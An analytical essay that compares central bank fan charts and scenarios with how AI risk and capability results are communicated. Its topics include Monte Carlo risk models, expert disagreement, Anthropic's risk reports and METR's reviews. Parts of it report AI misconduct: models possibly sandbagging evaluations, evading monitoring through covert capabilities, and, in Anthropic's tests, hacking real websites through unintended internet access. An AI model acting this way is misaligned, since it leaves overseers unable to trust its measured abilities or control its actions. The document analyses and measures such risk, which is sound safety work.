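Scenarios would add information that a fan chart can't provide. Bernanke suggests using them to compare the effects of different interest rates, estimate the damage from a risk such as higher energy prices, and see how the forecast would change if a key belief about the economy were wrong. They can also help explain past forecast errors. Staff rerun an old forecast with the energy prices, interest rates and other conditions that occurred, and any error that remains must come from something else, such as the model or the committee's judgement. The Bank of England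 used this method in its January 2026 evaluation, published in response to the review.

### One large shock, and two possible futures

*Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026) raises two further objections, which would apply even if the committee's judgement were excellent. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an international organisation owned by central banks, published the study in March.

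One large shock can make later fans much wider, because forecasters usually base the width on past errors. Suppose a bank has made 39 quarterly forecasts with errors of 1 point each, and then one with an error of 10 points. The root mean squared error rises from 1 to √((39 + 100) / 40), or about 1.9, so the next fan is almost twice as wide. The BIS study shows the same effect in an economic model of the G7 countries, where including the pandemic greatly widened the fan for growth.

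The BIS study warns that very wide fans can obscure a central bank's message and make people doubt its ability to forecast. This is a poor reason to narrow a fan if large shocks have become more common. If a shock was exceptional, forecasters can give the resulting errors less weight, as the Bank did with its errors from 2020, or set aside the most extreme ones, as Mitchell and Weale did.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a fan with a single peak misrepresents the future when there are two distinct possibilities, as in 2020, when nobody knew whether a COVID-19 vaccine would arrive soon. Suppose the economy will grow by about 6% with a vaccine and shrink by about 2% without one, the two cases are equally likely, and the standard deviation within each case is 1 percentage point. The average forecast is growth of 2%. A fan based on a bell curve with the same average and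 overall spread would be darkest around 2% and give a 19% chance that growth will be between 1% and 3%, when the true chance is about 0.1%.

A fan centred on the most likely outcome would force the Bank of England to choose one of the two peaks and treat the other as a remote risk. Two scenarios, one with a vaccine and one without, would be much clearer. AI evaluators face a similar problem if they suspect a model of deliberately underperforming. Its ability is either close to the measured score or far above it, and a single range around a value in between would describe neither case well.

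Few central banks have followed Bernanke's advice to abolish the charts. In the BIS study of 25 central banks with inflation targets or similar policies, almost 75% published fan charts in 2025, only slightly fewer than in 2019. The share publishing scenarios rose from about 25% before the pandemic to about 45%. These shares amount to about 18 banks with fan charts and 11 with scenarios, so at least four must have published both. The study also found that some banks now give the charts less prominence. Central banks seem to be adding scenarios more often than replacing fan charts with them.

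### Taylor's defence of the fan

Taylor (2026), a member of the Monetary Policy Committee, defended fan charts in *Central reservations* in June 2026, arguing that they let forecasters acknowledge uncertainty, show when the risks are greater on one side, and remind people that a single forecast is fragile. In Taylor's view, the charts' reputation suffered mainly because the central forecast and the skew were sometimes wrong. Taylor also accepted that the Bank had mixed statistics from past errors with ad hoc judgements, and had lacked a separate way to discuss extreme events.

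Taylor agrees with Bernanke that one of the main causes of the trouble is that market interest rates have been a very poor guide to actual rates over the past 20 years. Taylor thinks the Bank may need to stop relying on them. Sweden's central bank, for example, publishes its own forecast of the interest rate it will set. They disagree about whether fan charts should be improved or dropped.

Taylor's main argument is that when a central bank drops the chart, "the fan is still there". Dropping it doesn't make the future any more certain, and the forecast may look more precise than it is. When the forecast misses by an ordinary amount, the Bank loses credibility that a fan might have protected. This is a good argument against publishing a central forecast alone, and the 2026 experiment gives it some support. It is less effective against Bernanke, who wanted the Bank to publish its past errors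 beside the forecast. It also doesn't address the problem of two distinct futures, because a fan around a better central forecast would still have only one peak.

### What the Bank did in 2026

In April 2026, after conflict in the Middle East had driven up energy prices, the Bank of England went further than Bernanke had recommended. Its *Monetary Policy Report* that month contained three scenarios and no central forecast. According to Taylor, the Bank had omitted a central forecast only once before in recent memory, in May 2020, when it published a single "illustrative scenario" for the pandemic.

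In Scenario A, energy prices followed the path that markets expected, and weak spending stopped the shock from spreading to wages and other prices. In Scenario B, energy prices stayed high for longer and had a modest effect on wages and other prices. Inflation rose to a little over 3.5% by the end of 2026 in both scenarios, then fell to around the 2% target. In Scenario C, a much larger and longer energy shock pushed inflation above 6% in early 2027, and it was still about 2.5% at the end of the period.

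Three months later, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (July 2026) included a central forecast again. It described the forecast as a baseline that most of the committee considered reasonable, and presented a milder and an adverse scenario alongside it.

| | Milder scenario | Central forecast | Adverse scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price, compared with the central forecast | 3% lower | – | 30% higher |
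| Gas price, compared with the central forecast | 6% lower | – | 60% higher |
| Inflation, third quarter of 2026 | 2.7% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Inflation, third quarter of 2027 | 2.4% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Inflation, third quarter of 2028 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Inflation, third quarter of 2029 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

The July report also kept fan charts for inflation, growth and unemployment, more than two years after Bernanke recommended abolishing them. But the Bank now bases them only on past forecast errors, and they are no longer skewed. This addresses Bernanke's complaint about ungrounded adjustments and makes the charts similar to the Federal Reserve's simpler ranges.

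The new fans have their own drawback. The committee thought inflation was more likely to be surprisingly high than surprisingly low, but the July fan doesn't show this. The scenarios do, because inflation in 2027 is 1.5 points above the central forecast in the adverse scenario and only 0.2 points below it in the milder one. Readers who look only at the fan chart will therefore get a different impression of the risks from those who look at the scenarios.

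By November, energy prices had risen sharply again. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (November 2026) again had a central forecast and two scenarios, and the committee raised interest rates from 3.75% to 4%. The new central forecast put inflation at 4.9% in the second quarter of 2027. That was worse than the adverse scenario from July, just over three months earlier, in which inflation peaked at 4.5% in the same quarter.

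This partly vindicates the scenario. Between July and November, gas prices for future delivery rose by about 65% and oil prices by more than a third, close to what the adverse scenario had assumed. A reader of that scenario would have had a good idea of how such a rise would affect the inflation forecast. They could not have learned this from the July fan chart, because it doesn't connect outcomes with causes. But the July report gave no probability for the adverse scenario, and said only that higher inflation than in that scenario was possible but less likely. A reader in November therefore could not tell whether the Bank had been unlucky or had made the scenario too mild.

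### What scenarios cannot do

Without probabilities, the same scenarios are compatible with very different views of the risk. Suppose the July central forecast has a 95% chance and the adverse scenario 5%. Average inflation for the third quarter of 2027 is then about 2.7%. If the adverse scenario has a 40% chance, the average is 3.2%. A committee might set interest rates differently in the two cases, although the chart would be the same.

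The probability a bank gives for one of a scenario's assumptions may not apply to the outcome. Taylor revealed that staff had set energy prices in Scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile, based on the prices of energy options. But the scenario also assumed strong effects on wages and other prices, so inflation did not necessarily have a 5% chance of being as high as in Scenario C. Those effects might not have followed, or inflation might have risen as much for another reason.

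Taylor suggests publishing some guidance on probabilities with the scenarios. The Bank would first have to decide which range of outcomes each scenario represents, since the chance of inflation following any one line exactly is practically zero. Choosing the probabilities would then take the same kind of judgement used to set the skew of the fan charts, and Bernanke found that judgement poorly grounded. Scenarios avoid false precision only if they omit probabilities, which many readers want.

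Scenarios also don't give a best guess. None of the three April scenarios was the committee's view of what was most likely, and Taylor warned that if a central bank doesn't give a central view, markets and commentators will supply one. With an odd number of scenarios, people may assume the middle one is the forecast, a point Taylor credits to Charles Goodhart, a former committee member. In June, Taylor published what the traditional central forecast would have been in April. It lay between Scenarios A and B, so anyone who had taken B as the forecast would have been slightly too pessimistic about inflation.

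Taylor also argues that scenarios depend on a central forecast, because staff build each one by changing something in the baseline. If the baseline is wrong, all the scenarios are wrong too. The July report suggests that scenarios also depend on some kind of fan. To help choose them, the Bank used a new method that compares their spread with a reference probability distribution. This is a sensible check, and publishing the comparison beside the scenarios would help readers judge how extreme they are.

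Using scenarios also means choosing which risks to show. Central banks rarely publish more than one or two scenarios at a time, according to the BIS study, so they can draw attention to one danger and away from others that matter just as much. The July scenarios covered only energy prices and their effects. The Bank acknowledged that they left out other risks to inflation, including extreme weather and the AI boom, which was raising microchip prices. A fan chart based on past errors includes risks nobody has named, if similar surprises caused some of those errors.

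Choosing how severe to make a scenario is just as difficult. A scenario close to the central forecast is more likely to happen but adds little information, while readers may dismiss a more informative, extreme scenario as too unlikely to matter. The BIS study found this problem in its own examples, which needed shocks that were unusually large by historical standards to produce visibly different results.

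More scenarios would cover more risks, but the number grows quickly with each added source of uncertainty. The April scenarios changed both the energy shock and its knock-on effects on wages and other prices, so readers could not tell how much each contributed. Taylor therefore plotted all nine combinations of three energy paths and three strengths of knock-on effect. The energy shock explained most of the differences in the first year, while the knock-on effects mattered more in the second and third. This finding was useful, but the chart had nine lines for inflation alone, and four sources of uncertainty at three levels each would require 81.

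The results also depend on how the central bank reacts. In one BIS example, a surge in spending would add 2 percentage points to inflation over two years if interest rates stayed the same, but only about half as much if the central bank raised them. The first version exaggerates the likely inflation, while the second may leave readers wondering why higher rates are necessary, because it shows inflation rising less. The Bank of England used the same market path for interest rates in all its April and July scenarios and showed the effects of different policies separately. A scenario about a dangerous AI model should likewise state whether it assumes the developer adds safeguards in time, because the harm depends heavily on that.

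## Can the probability of catastrophic harm be given as a range?

To estimate the probability of a scenario, a risk analyst breaks it into steps, estimates the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. Cybersecurity analysts already do something similar with FAIR, a leading method described in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). They split a risk into measurable factors and run simulations to estimate the expected loss in dollars per year. Scarce data and rapid change are major problems for such models, according to the same paper, and both are worse for AI catastrophes.

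### A three-step example

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the probability that, in the next year, somebody will use an AI model to attack a power grid and cause a disaster. The analyst makes the following estimates.

| Step | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group attempts an attack with the model's help | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| The group gets into the grid's control systems | 10% | 5% to 20% |
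| The intrusion causes severe harm | 5% | 2.5% to 10% |

Multiplying the best guesses gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1%. To get a range, the analyst runs a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value at random from each step's distribution, multiplies the three values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle 90% of the products form the combined range.

If the analyst's errors on the three steps are unrelated, and each estimate is as likely to be half the true value as double it, the combined range is about 0.03% to 0.33%. The top of this range is 11 times the bottom, compared with four times for each step. Multiplying the three low ends and the three high ends would give a wider range, from 0.0125% to 0.8%, but the true probability would be at either end only if the analyst were badly wrong in the same direction on all three steps.

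The three errors could easily move together. If the model is better at hacking than the tests suggested, more groups will try to use it, more of them will get in, and they will do more damage once inside. If the errors always move together, the range is 0.0125% to 0.8%. The average of the simulated probabilities also rises, from 0.13% to 0.22%, so the expected harm is higher even though the best guess is still 0.1%.

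The analyst can also get the best guess wrong by ignoring how the steps depend on one another. The 10% for getting in must describe the groups that would try. If the analyst uses the rate for hackers in general, but the groups that attack power grids get in 30% of the time, the answer should be 0.3%. Safeguards can also fail together. Two filters that each miss 10% of dangerous requests would together miss 1% if their failures were unrelated, but 5% if half the requests that get past one also get past the other.

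### Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, and its co-authors applied this approach to real kinds of cyberattack in late 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses it to build nine risk models. Each model breaks an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do.

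The researchers first use historical data to estimate a baseline, the risk without AI. Experts then judge how each factor would change if a model reached a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper that reviews the method, explains that the researchers fit a beta distribution to the experts' estimates of each probability and combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. A beta distribution is a curve that stays between 0% and 100%. For example, one with the weight of 2 successes and 18 failures has an average of 10% and a 90% range of about 2% to 23%.

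Small increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in expected harm. If AI increases the number of attackers by 20%, their attempts by 30%, their success rate by 50% and the damage per successful attack by 10%, the expected harm is 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.5 × 1.1, or about 2.6 times the baseline. An evaluator who looked only at the success rate would estimate 1.5 times the baseline.

This ratio can be more reliable than the total. Suppose one type of attack causes between $10 million and $1 billion of damage a year, and AI multiplies the damage by two or three. The total would then be uncertain by more than a factor of 100, but it would still be reasonable to say that AI at least doubles the damage. SaferAI's results therefore include the proportional increase in expected harm, as well as the uncertainty about total risk and how much each factor contributes to it.

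The link between test scores and attacks is the weakest part of the estimate. No historical data show how many more companies criminals would break into if a model's Cybench score rose from 50% to 80%, so the experts have to guess. The simulation combines their guesses correctly, but running it a million times adds no information about whether the guesses are right.

The researchers also used language models to simulate experts, which makes it practical to produce many estimates, and compared the resulting uplift with estimates from people. Close agreement among simulated experts would be weak evidence, because estimates from the same language model are far from independent.

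### When the experts disagree

A range of 1% to 10% from a panel of experts could mean that half the panel is confident the risk is about 1% and the other half is equally confident it is about 10%. It could also mean that everybody's best guess is 3%, and each person thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. In the first case, somebody is wrong, and it would be worth finding out why. In the second, the experts agree and need better evidence.

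Surveying more experts doesn't necessarily make the estimate more accurate. Surveying 400 people instead of 100 halves the width of the confidence interval around the panel's average, but that interval shows the uncertainty about what experts of this kind believe, not about the probability of catastrophic harm. If they have all read the same papers, they may all be wrong by the same amount.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median was 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 0.4% if there were also stronger safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of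 DNA orders.

The medians show how much the experts thought a capability result would change the risk, though not how uncertain any one expert was. The experts estimated that reaching that score would multiply the risk by five, and that the safeguards would remove most of the increase. A developer can use that information even if the true baseline is 0.1% or 1%.

Most participants in the forecast expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests with SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. This suggests that the experts' knowledge of biology didn't guarantee that they understood what AI could do, though it doesn't prove the 1.5% estimate wrong.

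The institute found a much larger disagreement in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Weeks of discussion barely changed either group's estimates. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

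Any single number for the two groups depends heavily on how the analyst combines their estimates. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean is about 1.5%, and neither group believes either figure. As with the forecasts for an economy with and without a vaccine, showing both estimates and explaining why the groups differ is more informative than combining them.

### The case against numbers

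The most serious objection is that nobody can check whether the ranges are calibrated. By the rule of three, about 300 years without a catastrophe would be needed to rule out, with 95% confidence, an annual probability of catastrophe above 1%. That assumes the risk stays constant, but AI models change every few months. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the risk of losing control of AI is hard to bound even over a few months, because AI that speeds up its own development might suddenly become able to overpower states.

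Numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement. The range in the power grid example, 0.03% to 0.33%, came from three guesses, but a reader may reasonably assume that somebody had data good enough to distinguish 0.33% from 0.4%.

The range also leaves out anything the analyst didn't think of. Suppose a risk model gives a probability of 0.1%, and there is a 5% chance that it omits something important enough to make the true probability 10%. The overall probability is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. Most of that comes from the possibility that the risk model omits something, which estimating the listed steps more carefully would not reduce.

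These are good reasons to distrust a precise range, but they apply to words such as "low" too. Someone who writes "low" has no better record of outcomes to go on than someone who writes 0.1%, and can overlook the same causes. Words are also harder to prove wrong. Cotra complains that AI companies' claims about loss of control are far too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly.

When each step has a number, a critic can point to the one that seems wrong. Someone who accepts everything in the power grid example except the 5% chance of severe harm can replace it with 20% and get an overall probability of 0.4%. Without numbers, two people who both call the risk "low" may never find out that one means 0.01% and the other 2%. Forecasts about some of the steps leading to a catastrophe, such as the one about virology scores, can also be checked even when a forecast of the catastrophe itself can't.

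Analysts should therefore publish numbers, mainly to compare risks and find the assumptions that matter most. They should not present a range as if testing had shown a 90% chance that it contains the true probability.

### How people read "very unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to make words about likelihood precise by giving each one a probability range. "Likely" means at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

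Readers do not follow the definitions given for probability terms such as "very likely". In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked Americans to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probability each author had in mind. People's answers were much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Letting them consult the IPCC's definitions did not solve this. Putting the numbers beside the words in each sentence worked better.

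*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu and colleagues, 2014) reports a repeat of the experiment with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. The same pattern appeared nearly everywhere, and the numbers helped again. A developer that defines "very unlikely" on page 22 of a report and uses it on page 39 should expect many readers to supply their own meaning.

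The lowest category on the IPCC's scale is also too broad for catastrophic risk. Annual probabilities of 0.9% and 0.001% are both "exceptionally unlikely", but over 30 years they add up to about 24% and 0.03%. A government would treat those two risks very differently.

"Low risk" is vaguer still. It could mean that a catastrophe is improbable, or that a fairly probable failure would do limited harm.

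### What Anthropic meant by "low"

Anthropic has used words of this kind in a series of reports on misalignment risk, the risk that a model itself acts harmfully. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a model's actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. A later Anthropic report used almost the same phrase. In August 2026, the company changed the rating to "low".

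The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers models that existed on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Its argument has the form of a quantitative risk model, but Anthropic describes the quantities in words instead of giving numbers. The report divides misalignment into known problems, unknown problems that appear across many situations (pervasive), and unknown problems that appear only in particular ones (context-dependent). The risk from each kind is the probability that it exists, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

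| Claim in the August report | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Unknown severe pervasive misalignment exists | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| Safeguards would mitigate harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| Safeguards would mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
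| Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately | Low |

Anthropic concludes that these claims imply a "very low" risk from the pathways it covers, then raises the rating to "low" because of increased uncertainty. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the caution but points out that the extra step was unnecessary, because the total risk can't be very low if the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is already low.

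These verbal estimates are compatible with a wide range of probabilities. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" can mean a probability as high as 10%. If there is a 10% chance that unknown pervasive misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" to be mitigated means 60%, the chance of misalignment that safeguards fail to contain is 4%, before accounting for how much harm would follow. If "very unlikely" means 0.1% instead, the chance is 0.04%, and few people would describe both 4% and 0.04% as very low.

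The claims also depend on one another. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of them would fail if models had strong covert capabilities, meaning they could plan and carry out harmful actions undetected by Anthropic's monitoring. Suppose "unlikely" means a 10% chance that models have these capabilities, and that the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is 20% if they do and 1% if they don't. The total chance of such misalignment is then 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2.9%, and about two thirds of it comes from the case in which models have the capabilities. Anthropic offers four arguments that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but several rely on Anthropic being able to see what its models are doing, so they give less reassurance than four independent arguments would.

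Anthropic also argues that a model would need repeated attempts to cause a catastrophe and would probably get caught at least once. If monitoring detects 20% of attempts, the chance of catching at least one in 20 is 99%. But that assumes each attempt is detected or missed independently of the others. If there is a 30% chance that nobody is monitoring the place where the model acts, the figure falls to 69%. Mowshowitz gives a reason to take this possibility seriously: in some of Anthropic's own tests, models had internet access that it hadn't intended, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed past tests after the incidents at OpenAI.

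Mowshowitz's criticism of the threat list is harder to answer. Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely or that safeguards would stop it. Showing this for the eight does little to rule out dangers nobody thought of, unless the eight are representative of those dangers.

### METR's review

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low as of July. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

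These two judgements are consistent if one concerns the best guess and the other the top of the range. Suppose two reviewers share a best guess of 0.1% for the probability of catastrophe. One is nearly sure the probability is below 0.3%, while the other can't exclude 5%. Both could write "low", but only the first could confidently rule out a serious danger. Jurkovic and colleagues sound more like the second reviewer. A numerical range would have made this clear in the verdict itself and shown how far they differed from Anthropic.

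They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Their conclusion could therefore soon stop being true as models improve. It also depends on capability tests, which give only a lower bound on what the models can do.

The review is useful but limited evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR says the conclusions did not change while Anthropic checked the review before publication.

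The ratings for automated AI research are no easier to interpret. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk "low" by August but was noticeably less confident because models had reached the top of its best tests. Greater uncertainty left this rating unchanged, although it had changed the rating for misalignment.

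METR had much more access for its next assessment, including extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also found it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's decision not to declare the threshold crossed was probably right if "plausible" means 10%, but probably wrong if it means 60%.

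## How should a result be presented to people who must act on it?

The people who act on a capability result are mainly a developer's leaders, who decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, and government officials who may want to step in. They can't work out what to do from a verdict such as "low" or "plausible". A range is more useful, but only if they know what it covers and have agreed beforehand how to act on it.

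### What carries over from fan charts

People can check each Bank of England inflation forecast against the UK's monthly inflation figures. They can rarely check a capability test result this way. If a model scores 40% and nobody misuses it, the score could still have been far too low, and the developer may replace the model within months. The closest equivalent is a retest with more questions, better tools or a larger budget, as when METR enlarged its task suite and made new estimates for seven models. Evaluators can use retests to check whether their score ranges are well calibrated, but not whether their probabilities of catastrophe are.

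Developers also have a financial stake in the verdict. On 17 November 2026, Anthropic offered investors about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). This stake could bias a developer for or against finding that a model has crossed a safety threshold, because crossing one brings extra duties but investors may like the faster progress behind it. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. Independent evaluators have less at stake, though they still depend on developers for access. Chan and Huamani reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR takes no payment for its work but accepts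 access and computing from the companies.

Secrecy is the other large difference. Outside economists could test the Bank's fans because both the forecasts and the outcomes were public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is good practice, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words as quoted in Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

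Several lessons from central banking apply even without monthly data or full openness. Ranges calculated from a calm period become too narrow when it ends, so an evaluator should take little comfort from a run of slowly improving models. Bernanke found little basis for the committee's adjustments to its fan charts, which is a reason to show calculated uncertainty and judgement separately. An evaluator should state the tools and computing budget used in a test, which are like a forecast's conditioning assumptions. A single range can't describe two distinct possibilities, such as that a model is weak or that it is pretending to be weak.

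The widths of the Bank's fans don't apply to capability results. Much of the evidence that fan charts protect a forecaster's credibility doesn't apply either, because the protection appeared after people saw that a forecast was badly wrong, and readers of a capability result may never see it proved wrong.

### A score near a threshold

Suppose a model answers 16 of 40 virology questions correctly. Its score is 40%, and the 90% Wilson interval runs from 28% to 53%. Before the test, the developer decided that a true success rate above 50% would call for safeguards. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on 40%, then

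standard deviation = (53 − 28) / (2 × 1.645) = 7.6 points

distance to the threshold = (50 − 40) / 7.6 = 1.32 standard deviations

About 9% of a bell curve lies further out than that, so the model has about a 9% chance of being above the threshold. The figure depends on the method. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely gives nearly 11%.

This calculation covers only the uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the test. Suppose the evaluator also expects stronger elicitation to add 5 points, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The centre moves to 45%. If the two errors are independent, their standard deviations combine to √(7.6² + 5²), or 9.1 points. The threshold is then only 0.55 standard deviations away, and the chance of being over it rises to about 29%. The 90% range becomes 30% to 60%.

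Most of the increase comes from moving the centre of the range. If the evaluator had widened the range to allow for elicitation but left it centred on 40%, the chance would have risen only to 14%. The 29% figure is probably still a little low, because it comes from a bell curve that allows a 16% chance that stronger elicitation would lower the score, and an evaluator could always keep the higher of the two scores. Ruling out negative gains raises the chance to about 34%.

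### Choosing a rule

There are two ways to be wrong. The developer can release a dangerous model without safeguards, or put safeguards on a model that doesn't need them. Suppose the first mistake costs ten times as much as the second. If p is the chance of being over the line, adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which is true when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. Before the allowance for elicitation, the decision is almost a tie. Afterwards, with p at 29%, releasing the model without safeguards has an expected cost of 2.9 units, compared with 0.7 for adding them.

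The calculation assumes that the safeguards work, that every model over the line is equally harmful, and that the developer has only these two options. If the safeguards prevented only half the harm, the break-even point would be about 17%. The tenfold ratio is also an assumption. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may test more models than necessary because missing a harmful capability has worse consequences than extra testing, but it doesn't estimate how much worse. But at 29%, adding safeguards is right for any ratio above about 2.4, so people who think the ratio is 5 and people who think it is 50 can agree on what to do.

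Other decision rules have an implicit cost ratio. The next table applies four rules to the example, after the allowance for elicitation.

| Rule | Add safeguards if | Decision | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | The best guess is above 50% | No | 1 to 1 |
| Safety buffer of 10 points | The test score is 40% or more | Yes, just | About 2.4 to 1 |
| Expected cost | The chance of being over the line is above 9% | Yes | 10 to 1 |
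| Upper bound | The top of the 90% range is above 50% | Yes | 19 to 1 |

Acting on the point estimate is a poor rule for dangerous capabilities because it treats overestimating and underestimating a capability as equally bad. Acting on the upper bound is more cautious and doesn't require people to agree on how bad each mistake is, but it protects only against the sources of error that the range accounts for.

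A safety buffer is the easiest rule to follow and to check, but developers can leave its size vague. A 2025 version of Anthropic's policy allowed release under ordinary safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The expected cost calculation can be used to set the size. With a cost ratio of 10 to 1, the developer in this example should act on any score above about 33%, so the buffer should be 17 points. It is probably best to calculate the buffer this way before the test and then apply it without recalculating. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) likewise recommends agreeing on thresholds when designing an evaluation, not debating them while it is under way.

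The developer could also test further before deciding. If the model again scored 40% on a test with 200 questions, the chance of being over the line would fall only from 29% to about 21%, because the uncertainty about elicitation would remain. More questions are therefore unlikely to change this decision, and time would be better spent on improving the prompts and tools.

None of this gives the probability of harm, and knowing there is a 29% chance of crossing a threshold isn't much use if the threshold is badly chosen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability thresholds usually stand in for criteria about how much risk is acceptable, and that they suit some risks badly. Thresholds may also be unclear because, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), companies often don't specify whether they concern a model used by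 a novice or an expert.

### How the same range can support delay or alarm

A wide range usually doesn't prove that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. Someone who wants to delay safeguards can therefore demand proof of danger, while someone who wants to raise the alarm can demand proof of safety. In the example, the range runs from well below the threshold to above it, so each side can quote the end it prefers.

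A rule that requires proof of danger rewards bad testing. Suppose a developer adds safeguards only when the whole 90% range is above 50%. The model would need to score 65% to trigger them on a 40-question test, but 80% on a 10-question test. If the developer instead acts when the top of the range is above 50%, the shorter test triggers safeguards at a lower score, 30% rather than 38%, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test.

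Anthropic faced such a case in 2026. One way to reach its threshold for automated AI research is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Anthropic defines a doubling as two years' normal progress in one year. If models normally improve ninefold a year, measured in effective computing power, a doubled rate means they improve 81-fold in a year.

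Some estimates of the actual speed-up were below two, and others were above it. The figures below come from Brinsa and from Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's calculation from one indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, October 2026 | 1.9 |
| Confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
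| Same data, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

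Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and judged it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public wording was consistent with this estimate but made it sound safely below two. METR rightly suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

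Readers of METR's November assessment drew different conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the threshold had already been crossed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote "We are running out of time" and gave the speed-up a "CI" of about 1.3 to 3. Brinsa describes those two figures as rates that would not have surprised METR's team, so the range is an informal judgement, not a confidence interval. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, says most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

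On 10 November, in an earlier amendment to its share-offering document, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published a system card concluding that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns where the company's research is heading.

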